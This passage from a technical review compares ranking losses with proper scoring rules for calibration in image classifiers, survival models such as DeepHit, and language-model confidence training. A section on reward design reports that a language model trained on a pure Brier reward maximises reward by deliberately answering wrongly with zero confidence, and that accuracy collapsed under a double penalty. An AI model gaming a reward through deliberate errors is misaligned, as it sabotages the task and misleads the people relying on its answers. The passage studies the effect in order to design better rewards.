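| WideResNet | 0.931 → 0.931 | 0.885 → 0.864 | 0.923 → 0.986 |
| DenseNet | 0.931 → 0.914 | 0.862 → 0.843 | 0.916 → 0.982 |

Outlier detection improved greatly, while error detection stayed the same or got worse. AUROC doesn't fully reflect the harm to error detection. For WideResNet on CIFAR-10, AUROC barely changed, but at a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, the share of wrong predictions accepted rose from 30% to 39%.

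Outlier exposure also lowered confidence on ordinary images that the network classified correctly. Zhu and colleagues found that it packed the internal features of each class more tightly relative to the distance between classes. This helps separate the classes from outliers, but makes it harder to distinguish a typical member of a class from a misclassified image nearby. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) likewise reports that many popular methods for detecting outliers make errors on ordinary images harder to find.

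The *OpenMix* experiments did not measure ECE, so the effect on calibration is uncertain. Lower confidence on correct predictions could reduce calibration error in an overconfident network or increase it in a well-calibrated one.

Zhu and colleagues' own method adds a "reject" class and blends each outlier with an ordinary image. A blend that is 70% car and 30% outlier is labeled 0.7 car and 0.3 reject. The network ignores the reject class when it classifies new images. For WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the method raised error-detection AUROC from 0.931 to 0.948 and outlier AUROC from 0.923 to 0.969, although outlier exposure still detected outliers better.

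Tests of the method's separate parts suggest that the label given to blended images affects error detection. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave an error-detection AUROC of 0.901. Adding images blended with outliers lowered it to 0.871 when the outlier's share of the label was spread evenly over the ordinary classes, but raised it to 0.921 when that share went to the reject class.

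Moon and colleagues found that Correctness Ranking Loss improved outlier detection without training on any outliers. For a ResNet-110 trained on house numbers, it raised the AUROC for detecting unrelated photographs from a version of ImageNet from 0.930 to 0.988. For the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.826 to 0.863. These networks also ranked their ordinary errors better, so a network can have low confidence on unfamiliar images without getting worse at detecting errors.

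## What does survival analysis show about the trade-off?

Survival models predict when an event such as death, relapse or a cancelled subscription will happen. Some are trained with both a likelihood, which is a proper scoring rule, and a pairwise ranking loss, so they can be used to test directly how the ranking loss affects probabilities. In the best-controlled comparison, choosing settings to improve the ranking barely improved it and made the predicted probabilities worse. But a model trained only to rank patients can still give good probabilities if a separate step computes them afterwards.

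### Censoring, concordance and the integrated Brier score

A survival model usually outputs a curve that gives the probability of surviving past each point in time. Its training data are incomplete because follow-up often ends before the event. A patient who leaves a study alive at month 8 is censored, meaning researchers know only that any death came later. The table shows four patients and a model's predictions for them.

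| Patient | Last known month | Status | Predicted risk of death by month 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Died | 0.6 |
| B | 8 | Censored | 0.7 |
| C | 12 | Died | 0.5 |
| D | 20 | Censored | 0.2 |

The concordance index, the survival version of AUROC, is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient who died first had the higher predicted risk. A pair is comparable only if the earlier of its two times is an observed death. A is therefore comparable with B, C and D, and C with D, but B and C are not comparable because B may have died before or after C. The model orders three of these four pairs correctly, so concordance is 0.75. If two patients' predicted curves cross, their order changes over time. A time-dependent version of the index compares their risks at the time the first one died.

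The integrated Brier score (IBS) measures the probabilities themselves. At month 10, A has died, C and D are alive, and B's status is unknown. B gets a weight of zero, and patients still under observation count for more to make up for the loss. One of the three patients under observation at month 8 left then, so C and D each get a weight of 3/2. The Brier score at month 10 is

(1 × 0.4² + 1.5 × 0.5² + 1.5 × 0.2²) / 4 = 0.149

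The integrated Brier score (IBS) averages the Brier score over the whole follow-up period, and lower is better. It depends on both calibration and refinement, so a worse IBS alone does not prove that calibration got worse.

### DeepHit's loss

Changhee Lee, William Zame and two co-authors introduced DeepHit, a neural network for survival prediction, in 2018. It divides time into intervals and outputs the probability that the event falls in each one. For a patient who died, the likelihood part of its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the interval in which the patient died. For a censored patient, it is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of surviving past the censoring time.

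The ranking part covers every comparable pair in which patient i died before patient j. Its penalty is

exp(−(Fᵢ − Fⱼ)/σ)

where Fᵢ and Fⱼ are the predicted probabilities that each patient has died by the time of i's death. With σ = 0.1, the penalty is 2.7 if i's risk is 0.1 below j's, 0.37 if it is 0.1 above, and 0.007 if it is 0.5 above.

DeepHit can also predict several kinds of event at once. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) gives the full loss, in which each kind of event has its own ranking weight. Kvamme, Borgan and Scheel (2019), in *Time-to-Event Prediction with Neural Networks and Cox Regression*, use a simpler form for one kind of event:

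Total loss = α · likelihood + (1 − α) · ranking loss

The ranking weight is 1 − α, so the network trains on likelihood alone at α = 1 and on ranking alone at α = 0.

The true probabilities do not generally minimise the ranking part. Suppose one patient always has twice the other's hazard, which is the rate of death among people still alive. If one of them dies while the other is alive, it is twice as likely to be the first patient. The expected penalty at that time is lowest when their predicted risks differ by (σ/2) · ln 2, or about 0.35σ. This preferred gap is the same at every time, while the true gap starts at zero, rises to at most 0.25 and shrinks again as both patients' risks approach 1. With σ = 1 the preferred gap is 0.35, which is always too wide. With σ = 0.1 it is 0.035, which is too narrow for most of that time. (This calculation is original, not a published result.)

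### Tuning DeepHit on concordance

Kvamme and colleagues compared DeepHit with several alternatives on four medical datasets. A Cox model gives each patient a score and multiplies a shared baseline hazard by the exponential of that score. Cox-Time lets the score change over time, and a random survival forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. The table gives concordance, then IBS, for five of the seven methods.

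| Method | SUPPORT | METABRIC | Rotterdam and GBSG | FLCHAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Cox model | 0.598 / 0.217 | 0.628 / 0.183 | 0.666 / 0.180 | 0.790 / 0.096 |
| Neural Cox model, pairwise loss | 0.613 / 0.213 | 0.643 / 0.174 | 0.669 / 0.171 | 0.793 / 0.093 |
| Cox-Time | 0.629 / 0.212 | 0.662 / 0.172 | 0.677 / 0.169 | 0.790 / 0.102 |
| Random survival forest | 0.634 / 0.212 | 0.652 / 0.176 | 0.669 / 0.171 | 0.786 / 0.093 |
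| DeepHit | 0.642 / 0.223 | 0.675 / 0.184 | 0.670 / 0.178 | 0.792 / 0.120 |

DeepHit had the best concordance on two datasets and came close on the other two, but it had the worst IBS of all seven methods on three of the four. Kvamme and colleagues attribute the poor IBS to having tuned DeepHit by concordance, which favoured small values of α and so gave the ranking loss more weight.

The same thing happened on a much larger dataset, with about 1.8 million training records from the music streaming service KKBox. The search chose α = 0.001. DeepHit had the highest concordance, at 0.888 against 0.870 for the next best method, but its IBS of 0.147 was worse than even a linear Cox model's 0.127. Cox-Time's IBS was 0.107.

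Tuning on concordance did not have this effect on the random survival forest, which kept a good IBS on all four medical datasets. A forest has no ranking weight for the search to raise, so this result supports the explanation that the ranking weight was responsible. However, Kvamme and colleagues did not report results for DeepHit with α fixed at 1, so other differences between DeepHit and the other models could account for part of the gap.

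### The same network tuned in two ways

The October 2026 benchmark by Alberge and colleagues removes most of those differences. It tests three losses: a likelihood, the same likelihood with DeepHit's ranking term, and a second proper loss. The last trains the network directly on the probability that each kind of event has happened by a given time, and weights the data to correct for censoring.

Alberge and colleagues trained four types of network with each loss on 20 tabular datasets, ten of which had two or three competing kinds of event. They also tested three pretrained image networks and one simple network on three datasets of tumour images. For each combination, they tried 150 random settings and ran the search twice, once choosing the settings with the best IBS and once those with the best concordance.

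The table shows the median changes for the loss with the ranking term. A positive change in IBS means worse predictions.

| Network | Ranking weight, chosen on IBS → on concordance | Change in concordance | Change in IBS | Cases with worse IBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, as in DeepHit | 0.44 → 0.54 | +0.0018 | +0.0069 | 17 of 22 |
| RealMLP | 0.34 → 1.00 | +0.0018 | +0.0150 | 14 of 19 |
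| TabM | 0.42 → 0.80 | +0.0020 | +0.0142 | 17 of 20 |
| SurvTRACE | 0.34 → 0.71 | +0.0006 | +0.0082 | 9 of 13 |
| All | 0.41 → 0.71 | +0.0018 | +0.0117 | 57 of 74 |

Choosing on concordance raised the median ranking weight from 0.41 to 0.71. Concordance improved by only 0.0018, and in only 45 of the 74 cases. IBS worsened by a median of 0.0117, about the difference between the best and worst of the seven methods Kvamme and colleagues tested on SUPPORT. IBS worsened most for RealMLP, whose median ranking weight rose almost to 1.

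Both searches used the same loss and outputs, so the change in IBS comes from the settings. The searches tuned other settings besides the ranking weight, such as the learning rate, so the ranking weight may not explain the whole change.

Even with settings chosen on IBS, the ranking term brought no clear benefit. On the datasets with competing events, RealMLP trained on likelihood alone had a median IBS 20% below that of a baseline that ignores patients' characteristics. With the ranking term, it was only 9% below. TabM's improvement fell from 27% to 18%, while the other two networks did about equally well with or without the term. On the image datasets, the loss with the ranking term performed worst on every network. Changing to the second proper loss mattered far more. On DeepHit's own type of network, it raised the improvement over the baseline from 12% to 26% on data with competing events.

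The benchmark also measured calibration in two ways. The first compares average predicted risk with the estimated rate in the population over time, and the loss with the ranking term had the largest errors. The second, D-calibration, checks whether people's predicted survival probabilities at the time of the event are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and results for the three losses overlapped heavily. Alberge and colleagues draw no conclusion from either result because each measure captures errors in the probabilities imperfectly and is hard to estimate. Their main finding is therefore about the overall accuracy of the probabilities. Worse calibration is a likely reason for the higher IBS, since concordance did not fall, but refinement can also worsen while concordance stays the same.

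Kvamme and colleagues found a larger concordance advantage for DeepHit, but they compared it with different kinds of model, most of which they had not tuned on concordance. When Alberge and colleagues kept the network fixed, most of the advantage disappeared. DeepHit's better ranking in the earlier study may therefore be due more to its flexible curves and its tuning than to the ranking loss.

### DeepHit's other source of error

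The original DeepHit has a second problem, which removing the ranking term would not solve. Its interval probabilities add up to 1, so it predicts that everyone will have had the event by the last time point. *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction* (2024) reports one dataset where a standard population estimate put survival past the last time point at 68%, while DeepHit put it at zero for every patient.

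*Continuous and Discrete-Time Survival Prediction with Neural Networks* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) removed this assumption by reserving some probability for survival past the last time point, and also dropped the ranking term. The resulting model did only slightly worse than one that predicts the hazard in each interval, so predicting interval probabilities is not a serious problem in itself.

The assumption also cannot explain the change in IBS between the two searches by Alberge and colleagues, since it would have affected both. *Toward a Well-Calibrated Discrimination via Survival Outcome-Aware Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Park and Lee, 2024) avoids the assumption by training a network that outputs hazards, so the network can predict that some patients will outlive the study. The paper, co-written by Changhee Lee, who led the original work on DeepHit, compares likelihood alone with two additions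 to it.

| Dataset | Training loss | Concordance | IBS | D-calibration tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METABRIC | Likelihood | 0.608 | 0.244 | 5 |
| | Likelihood + ranking | 0.643 | 0.267 | 0 |
| | Likelihood + contrastive loss | 0.688 | 0.183 | 6 |
| NWTCO | Likelihood | 0.711 | 0.102 | 10 |
| | Likelihood + ranking | 0.723 | 0.210 | 0 |
| | Likelihood + contrastive loss | 0.729 | 0.090 | 10 |

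Adding the ranking term doubled the integrated Brier score (IBS) on NWTCO, and the network then failed every D-calibration test on both NWTCO and METABRIC. This is the most direct evidence that a ranking term can damage calibration in survival models. The gains in concordance and the change in IBS on METABRIC were smaller than the variation between runs.

Lee and colleagues proposed the contrastive loss, which pushes apart the network's internal features for patients with very different survival times. Only the likelihood acts directly on the output probabilities. Concordance and IBS both improved on these datasets, so better ranking did not require worse probabilities. Lee and colleagues suspect that ranking losses do harm because they act directly on the predicted risks.

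Poor calibration also occurs without DeepHit's ranking term, so a badly calibrated survival model is not, on its own, evidence against a ranking loss. *The C-index illusion* (2026) found that good discrimination and good calibration do not always go together in Cox models and random survival forests. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026) tested 11 network designs on five types of cancer, and 166 of 290 tests rejected the hypothesis of correct calibration at the median event time. Recalibration after training corrected much of the miscalibration without affecting the ranking. *Isotonic Survival Regression* (2026) also improves the calibration of neural Cox models after training.

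### Ranking first, probabilities afterwards

In *Value-Monotonicity Matters*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) trained networks on a ranking loss with no likelihood term and obtained an IBS almost equal to that of the Cox loss. This seems to contradict the findings on DeepHit. Their loss applies a sigmoid to the difference between two patients' risk scores, which closely approximates the share of misordered pairs. The table gives averages over ten tabular datasets.

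| Loss | Concordance | IBS | Source of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid ranking loss | 0.785 | 0.131 | Baseline fitted after training |
| Cox loss | 0.781 | 0.130 | Baseline fitted after training |
| Discrete-time likelihood | 0.781 | 0.120 | Network output |
| DeepHit | 0.760 | 0.160 | Network output |
| Sigmoid ranking loss + likelihood | 0.780 | 0.274 | Baseline fitted after training |

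Chen and colleagues conclude that a pure ranking loss does not harm calibration once a nonparametric baseline converts its scores into survival curves. This result is compatible with the damage to calibration in DeepHit because DeepHit's ranking term changes the model's predicted probabilities, while the sigmoid loss changes only a risk score. A later step uses the observed deaths to convert that score into probabilities.

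This later step, the Breslow estimator, increases the baseline hazard at each death by

1 / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

where the sum covers everyone still at risk. Suppose two patients are at risk, with scores of ln 2 and 0, and one of them dies. The baseline increases by 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3, which adds 2/3 to the first patient's cumulative hazard and 1/3 to the second's. These add up to 1, the number of deaths. Adding a constant to both scores changes nothing, because the baseline shrinks to compensate. The estimator thus corrects the overall level, which a ranking loss leaves undetermined.

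It does not correct the spread of the scores. If both scores double, the additions become 0.8 and 0.2. The total is still right, but the first patient's predicted hazard is now four times the second's instead of twice.

The Cox loss gives the right spread if the Cox model's assumptions hold, and it is close to a ranking loss. It compares each patient who dies with everyone still at risk. Kvamme and colleagues showed that comparing the patient with only one other person, chosen at random, usually works well enough. The loss for each death is then the logistic ranking loss on the two people's scores. With unlimited data, this loss is lowest when the gap between the scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two hazards, which is what the Breslow estimator needs. The neural Cox model that Kvamme and colleagues trained this way had a lower IBS than DeepHit on all four medical datasets. The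 near-tie between 0.131 and 0.130 is therefore between two losses based on relative risk.

The sigmoid loss has no such guarantee. If one of two patients is more likely to die first, widening the gap between their scores always lowers the expected loss, so no finite gap is best. The loss depends only on score differences divided by a temperature, which Chen and colleagues fixed at 0.1. At that temperature, a score difference of 0.3 gives the same loss as a difference of 3 at a temperature of 1, but the Breslow estimator turns these differences into hazard ratios of about 1.35 and 20. The good IBS probably depends on a temperature and training length that happened to give the scores a reasonable spread. The discrete-time likelihood, which trains the probabilities directly, still had the best IBS.

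The hybrid's IBS averaged 0.274 but varied widely between datasets, which weakens Chen and colleagues' interpretation that adding a likelihood harms calibration. The hybrid had a lower IBS than the Cox loss on SUPPORT (0.092 against 0.126), FLCHAIN and PBC. On METABRIC its concordance was a respectable 0.695, but its IBS was 0.472, much worse than the score of about 0.25 from predicting a 50% chance of survival for everyone at all times.

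The hybrid ranked reasonably well but gave such poor probabilities that its scores seem to have had the wrong spread for conversion to probabilities. The likelihood part of its loss trains hazards for separate time intervals, but Chen and colleagues converted its risk score with the same Breslow step they used for the Cox scores. That step treats the score as the logarithm of a hazard ratio, which nothing in the hybrid's training ensures. This mismatch probably explains the poor IBS better than a general conflict between likelihood and ranking does.

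## Do ranking objectives help language models state their confidence?

A ranking objective can improve a language model's calibration, at least when the confidence scores are also trained with a proper scoring rule. In the best-controlled experiment, rewarding a wider gap in confidence produced lower calibration error than rewarding accurate probabilities. The scores were trained with log loss in both cases, and AUROC was not reported. A second method, which trains only on ranking, improved AUROC but was not tested for calibration.

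Unlike a survival model, which cannot influence the events it predicts, a language model in training can change its answers as well as its confidence. This creates a new way for a proper scoring rule to fail.

### Squared error as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to each question, a reward function scores them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward for reasoning depends only on whether the final answer is right, so expressing doubt does not increase the reward. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way, and the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.644 to 0.502, almost exactly chance.

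Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025 called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes a confidence c after its answer, and the reward is

y − (y − c)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p² − (c − p)²

This is highest when c equals p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, both accurate confidence and better answers increase it.

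The first y in the reward is essential. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed this by removing it in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. That leaves a pure Brier reward, −(y − c)², under which honest confidence earns −p(1 − p) on average, where p is the chance that the answer is right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns −0.21, but one that is certain to be wrong earns 0. A model can therefore earn the maximum by answering wrongly on purpose and stating zero confidence.

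Tan and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with different rewards. The table gives its accuracy on easy mathematics problems and on questions about supplied texts, where the relevant text is sometimes missing.

| Reward | Expected reward if honest | Text, easy | Text, medium | Text, hard | Mathematics, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
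| Brier only | −p(1 − p) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness with double Brier penalty | p(2p − 1) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| RLCR | p² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |

With the double penalty, a model that reports its confidence honestly earns a negative reward whenever p is below one half, so it does better by getting those questions wrong. Compared with the correctness-only reward, accuracy fell by 16% on easy text questions and 54% on hard ones, and it collapsed completely on the mathematics problems.

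This failure can occur only when the model generates its own answers during training. If the answers are already written, a loss on the stated confidence cannot encourage wrong ones. ConfTuner, a 2025 method by Li and colleagues, instead uses supervised fine-tuning with a version of the Brier loss for a fixed set of confidence values. Tan and colleagues note that it is not designed to improve accuracy.

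RLCR's reward can also be interpreted in terms of abstention. Suppose a quiz scores a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). Answering then beats abstaining, on average, only if the chance of being right exceeds t. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging such quizzes over many thresholds gives a reward that favours both honesty and accuracy. Weighting each threshold by 2(1 − t) gives RLCR's reward exactly.

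*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) puts a confidence target in the prompt instead of having the model state its confidence. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which the four-billion-parameter model abstained rose from 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still below the 90% target.

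### Rewarding a wider confidence margin

In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue that squared error is hard to combine with training for reasoning because it gives each confidence score its own noisy target. They instead propose reinforcement learning with confidence margin (RLCM), which rewards a gap between scores at different points in the same response.

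The method cuts the model's reasoning off at several lengths. At each cut, it makes the model answer immediately, four times over, and the share of right answers estimates how promising the reasoning is so far. A probe reads the model's activations at the cut and outputs a confidence score. Cuts where at least half the answers are right count as promising, and the rest as unpromising. The margin reward is

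mean confidence at promising cuts − mean confidence at unpromising cuts

and the total reward for a response is

±1 for the final answer + 0.1 · margin reward

Suppose four cuts lead to right answers 0%, 25%, 75% and 100% of the time, and the probe scores them 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The margin reward is 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40, which adds 0.04 to the total. A response with a right final answer receives at least 0.9, and one with a wrong final answer receives at most −0.9. The model therefore cannot increase its reward by making deliberate errors, although it can under a pure Brier reward.

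Unlike a hinge loss, this reward keeps growing as the gap widens. If it trained the probe directly, it would push the score of every promising cut towards 1, including one with only a 60% chance of success. But the probe learns only from log loss, with the share of right answers as its target. The margin reward trains only the language model, which can increase the reward by reasoning in ways that help the probe tell promising cuts from unpromising ones. Similarly, the contrastive loss that Lee and colleagues used in survival models left the output probabilities to the likelihood.

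The reward also depends partly on the level of the scores, as well as the gap between them. If all the cuts in a response are promising, the reward is their mean confidence, and if all are unpromising, it is minus their mean confidence.

### The same probe with different rewards

Wang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, ECE was 0.130 with the correctness-only reward, 0.189 with RLCR and 0.091 with RLCM. Accuracy was similar, at 62.1%, 61.0% and 61.8%.

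These figures do not isolate the effect of the reward, because the methods also obtained confidence in different ways. RLCM's probe was trained alongside the language model throughout, while the correctness-only model's probe was trained afterwards on responses to 80 problems. RLCR used no probe; its model wrote out its confidence. RLCR also did much better in the experiments by Finlay and colleagues, where the seven-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.092 with RLCR and 0.211 when trained on correctness alone.

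A second experiment by Wang and colleagues removes these differences. Four versions of the method use the same kind of probe, trained in the same way, and give the confidence reward a weight of 0.1. They differ only in the form of this reward and in whether it applies at the end of the response or at the intermediate cuts. The table gives accuracy, then ECE, on sets of competition problems.

| Confidence reward | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
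|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, at the end | 56.4% / 0.200 | 49.6% / 0.224 | 36.6% / 0.317 |
| Margin, at the end | 52.6% / 0.126 | 45.6% / 0.122 | 32.8% / 0.201 |
| Brier, at the cuts | 54.9% / 0.100 | 49.3% / 0.064 | 35.0% / 0.171 |
| Margin, at the cuts (RLCM) | 56.0% / 0.068 | 49.2% / 0.061 | 36.0% / 0.123 |

At the cuts, the margin reward gave a lower ECE than the Brier reward on all three sets, with similar or slightly better accuracy. This is the closest any of these studies comes to directly comparing a ranking objective with a proper scoring rule. The difference on AIME 2024 is too small to be meaningful with only 30 problems.

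The position of the reward had a larger effect than its form. On OlympiadBench, moving the Brier reward from the end to the cuts lowered ECE from 0.200 to 0.100, and then switching to the margin reward lowered it to 0.068. The margin reward at the end is not a real ranking objective, because it rewards confidence in right answers, never penalises confidence in wrong ones, and has no second score to compare.

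Even when the margin and Brier terms have equal weights, the margin term can reward the same change in confidence more. For a cut that always leads to a right answer, raising confidence from 0.8 to 0.9 improves the margin term by 0.1 but the Brier term by only 0.03. Wang and colleagues varied the margin's weight from 0.05 to 0.5, and ECE on AIME 2024 stayed between 0.061 and 0.077. Changing the weight of a Brier reward instead traded accuracy against calibration.

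The missing AUROC is a larger gap, because widening the separation between good and bad reasoning should improve discrimination first. Some indirect evidence comes from a voting test in which the model answers each question several times and each vote is weighted by its confidence. Compared with a simple majority vote, weighting raised accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8% for RLCM and from 71.9% to 72.3% for the correctness-only model, but lowered it from 68.3% to 67.5% for RLCR.

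### Ranking the verdicts of model judges

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, train a confidence estimator on a ranking loss alone. A language model judges which of two responses is better, and the estimator scores how likely the model is to agree with a human. A small neural network computes this score, which is between 0 and 1, from a list of the probabilities the model gives when its prompt contains different sets of example judgments.

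Training uses outcome pairs, each with one verdict that matched the human's and one that did not. If d is the first score minus the second and γ is the margin, the loss is

ln(1 + e^(−(d − γ)/0.1))

The program also adjusts the margin γ during training. Widening the margin reduces a penalty proportional to the size of the network's weights divided by γ, but some pairs cannot meet a wide margin, which pushes γ back down.

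This design comes from a bound on ranking errors. Let R be the probability that a random wrong verdict outscores a random right one, which is 1 minus AUROC if there are no ties. Let R̂ be the share of the m training pairs whose gap is smaller than γ. With probability 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + O(√[(Φ + ln(3m/δ)) / (γ²(m − 1))])

where Φ grows with the size of the network and its weights. A wider margin shrinks the second term but raises R̂.

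Like AUROC, the bound does not depend on the level of the scores, so it does not guarantee calibration. The gaps between scores are not reliable either. For two groups of verdicts with true accuracies of 80% and 60%, the true gap is 0.20, but the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.10 when γ is 0 and 0.25 when γ is 0.2.

Even as a statement about ranking, the bound is more useful as a guide to design than as a guarantee. Using the constants in the proof, a network with three layers of 64 units, weight matrices of norm 1, 5,000 pairs and a margin of 0.1 has a second term above 1,000, while R can never exceed 1. The bound also assumes independent pairs, but Jin and colleagues drew their 5,000 pairs from about 3,000 examples, so many pairs share a verdict. (The calculations in this paragraph and the previous one are original.)

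The method did rank verdicts better in practice. The table gives AUROC on two collections of human preferences.

| Judge | Data | Judge's own probability | Plain ranking loss | Adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval | 0.580 | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.665 | 0.703 | 0.713 |
| Llama3-70B | AlpacaEval | 0.599 | 0.673 | 0.705 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.746 | 0.752 | 0.787 |
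| Qwen2.5-72B | AlpacaEval | 0.599 | 0.659 | 0.706 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.754 | 0.761 | 0.784 |

The last two columns use the same inputs and network, but the adaptive version adds both a margin and a penalty on large weights, and either could explain the gain. More importantly, there is no comparison with the same network trained with log loss, which can also produce a good ranking. Without that comparison, the results do not show that a language-model judge benefits from a ranking loss.

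Jin and colleagues do not report ECE, and their application does not need calibrated scores. They use 500 verdicts with known human preferences to set a threshold, aiming for a 90% chance that the judge agrees with humans on at least 85% of accepted verdicts. In one set of experiments, which passed uncertain cases to stronger judges, test agreement reached 85% in 94.8% of runs on AlpacaEval and 92.7% on Chatbot Arena. On two other datasets, the rates were 79.2% and 51.6%. Some runs should fall short because each test set is a sample, but the 51.6% rate suggests that the method's assumptions did not hold on that dataset.

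Treating an uncalibrated score as a probability worked much worse. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 0.85 met the agreement target in no runs on two datasets and in about a third of runs on the other two.

### Proper scoring rules also differ in discrimination

Two training methods can differ in AUROC even if neither uses a ranking loss. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same 120-billion-parameter model with each of five strictly proper scoring rules. The model estimated the probability of later events from news articles, so AUROC here measures how well its estimates separated events that happened from those that did not.

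The rules weight errors differently. Of the two from the beta family, Beta(2,8) gives more weight to errors at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) to errors near 0.5. The training data, number of steps and other settings were the same. The table gives results on 965 new questions.

| Training reward | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.725 | 0.110 | 0.186 | 663 |
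| Log | 0.741 | 0.043 | 0.165 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.751 | 0.057 | 0.165 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.735 | 0.054 | 0.168 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.737 | 0.045 | 0.168 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.737 | 0.095 | 0.173 | 2,692 |

The Brier reward gave the best AUROC and the log reward the best ECE, although neither contains a ranking term. The main comparison used one training run per rule, and Turtel and colleagues warn that small differences depend on the random seed. The Brier-trained model also wrote more than twice as much as the log-trained one, so longer reasoning could explain its better ranking. These explanations are less convincing for the much higher ECE under Beta(8,8). That rule gives little reward for correcting probabilities far from 0.5, and most good forecasts in this dataset were probably well below 0.5, because only 28.5% of the events happened.

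Tan and colleagues found a similar effect on the level of confidence. Among rewards that favour both honesty and accuracy, those that penalise overconfidence less tended to produce more overconfident models. A proper scoring rule determines the best possible answer, but a model with limited training can still miss it by being overconfident or underconfident.

The target of the squared error also matters. In CALIBER, the model states one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. The target for the first is the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeed, and the target for the second is whether this particular answer is right. Finlay and colleagues compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods, using the same starting models, data and number of steps, and squared error for all the confidence rewards.

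| Method | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| CoCA-lite (confidence before reasoning) | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| DCPO-lite (mixed target) | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

At 30 billion parameters, CoCA-lite and CALIBER had almost the same ECE, but only CALIBER's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. CoCA-lite's AUROC of 0.508 suggests it gave nearly every answer the same confidence. At seven billion parameters, CALIBER had the best ECE and AUROC, so better calibration did not come with worse discrimination.

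Finlay and colleagues used the same mathematics problems to choose which training checkpoint to report, so these results may be slightly optimistic. CALIBER also had a separate first stage of training, so a fairer test swapped its two targets and kept a similar schedule. On trivia questions, the larger model's ECE was 0.256 with the swap and 0.111 without it, while AUROC barely differed (0.840 against 0.857). Calibration can therefore change substantially under squared error while the ranking stays almost the same.

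### A trade-off between methods

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering 347,496 responses from six reasoning models to questions in medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. The researchers, who also built the vision-language probe discussed earlier, left the reasoning models unchanged and trained more than ten kinds of confidence estimator. They tested the estimators on datasets not used in training. The table lists six of the estimators.

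| Estimator | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder reading the whole response | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| Same encoder, with the response divided into steps | 0.670 | 0.148 |
| Simple graph network on hidden states | 0.653 | 0.150 |
| Network on token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Confidence stated by the model itself | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Probe on individual steps | 0.598 | 0.197 |

Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that there is a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration, because the best AUROC (0.672) and the best ECE (0.148) belong to different estimators. But the trade-off is very small, since moving from the first estimator to the second improves ECE by 0.012 and lowers AUROC by 0.002, far less than the variation between reasoning models. Better discrimination mostly went with better calibration across the ten estimators in their main results, and the three with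 the lowest AUROC also had the three highest ECEs.

The way they selected settings provides stronger evidence of a conflict. In preliminary experiments, choosing settings by AUROC alone often produced very poor calibration. They therefore used a composite score:

0.6 · AUROC + 0.4 · (1 − ECE)

Under this score, a gain of 0.010 in AUROC offsets an increase of 0.015 in ECE. The second text encoder, which is better calibrated, scores higher than the first, at 0.743 against 0.739. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also rejected settings that did not identify at least half of the right answers and at least half of the wrong ones.

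AUROC, like a ranking loss, does not depend on the level of the scores. But neither the benchmark nor the preliminary finding isolates the effect of a ranking loss, because the benchmark compares different architectures and inputs, and the finding concerns how to choose among trained estimators.

### Calibration on easy and hard questions

Overall ECE can hide errors that differ between groups of questions. Wang and colleagues also report how much of the ECE comes from overconfident bins, so we can check for this. The signed calibration gap is the overconfident part minus the underconfident part. The table, calculated from their results, goes from the easiest set to the hardest. They did not report the Brier version on the first two sets.

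| Problem set | RLCM accuracy | Correctness only | Brier at the cuts | RLCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
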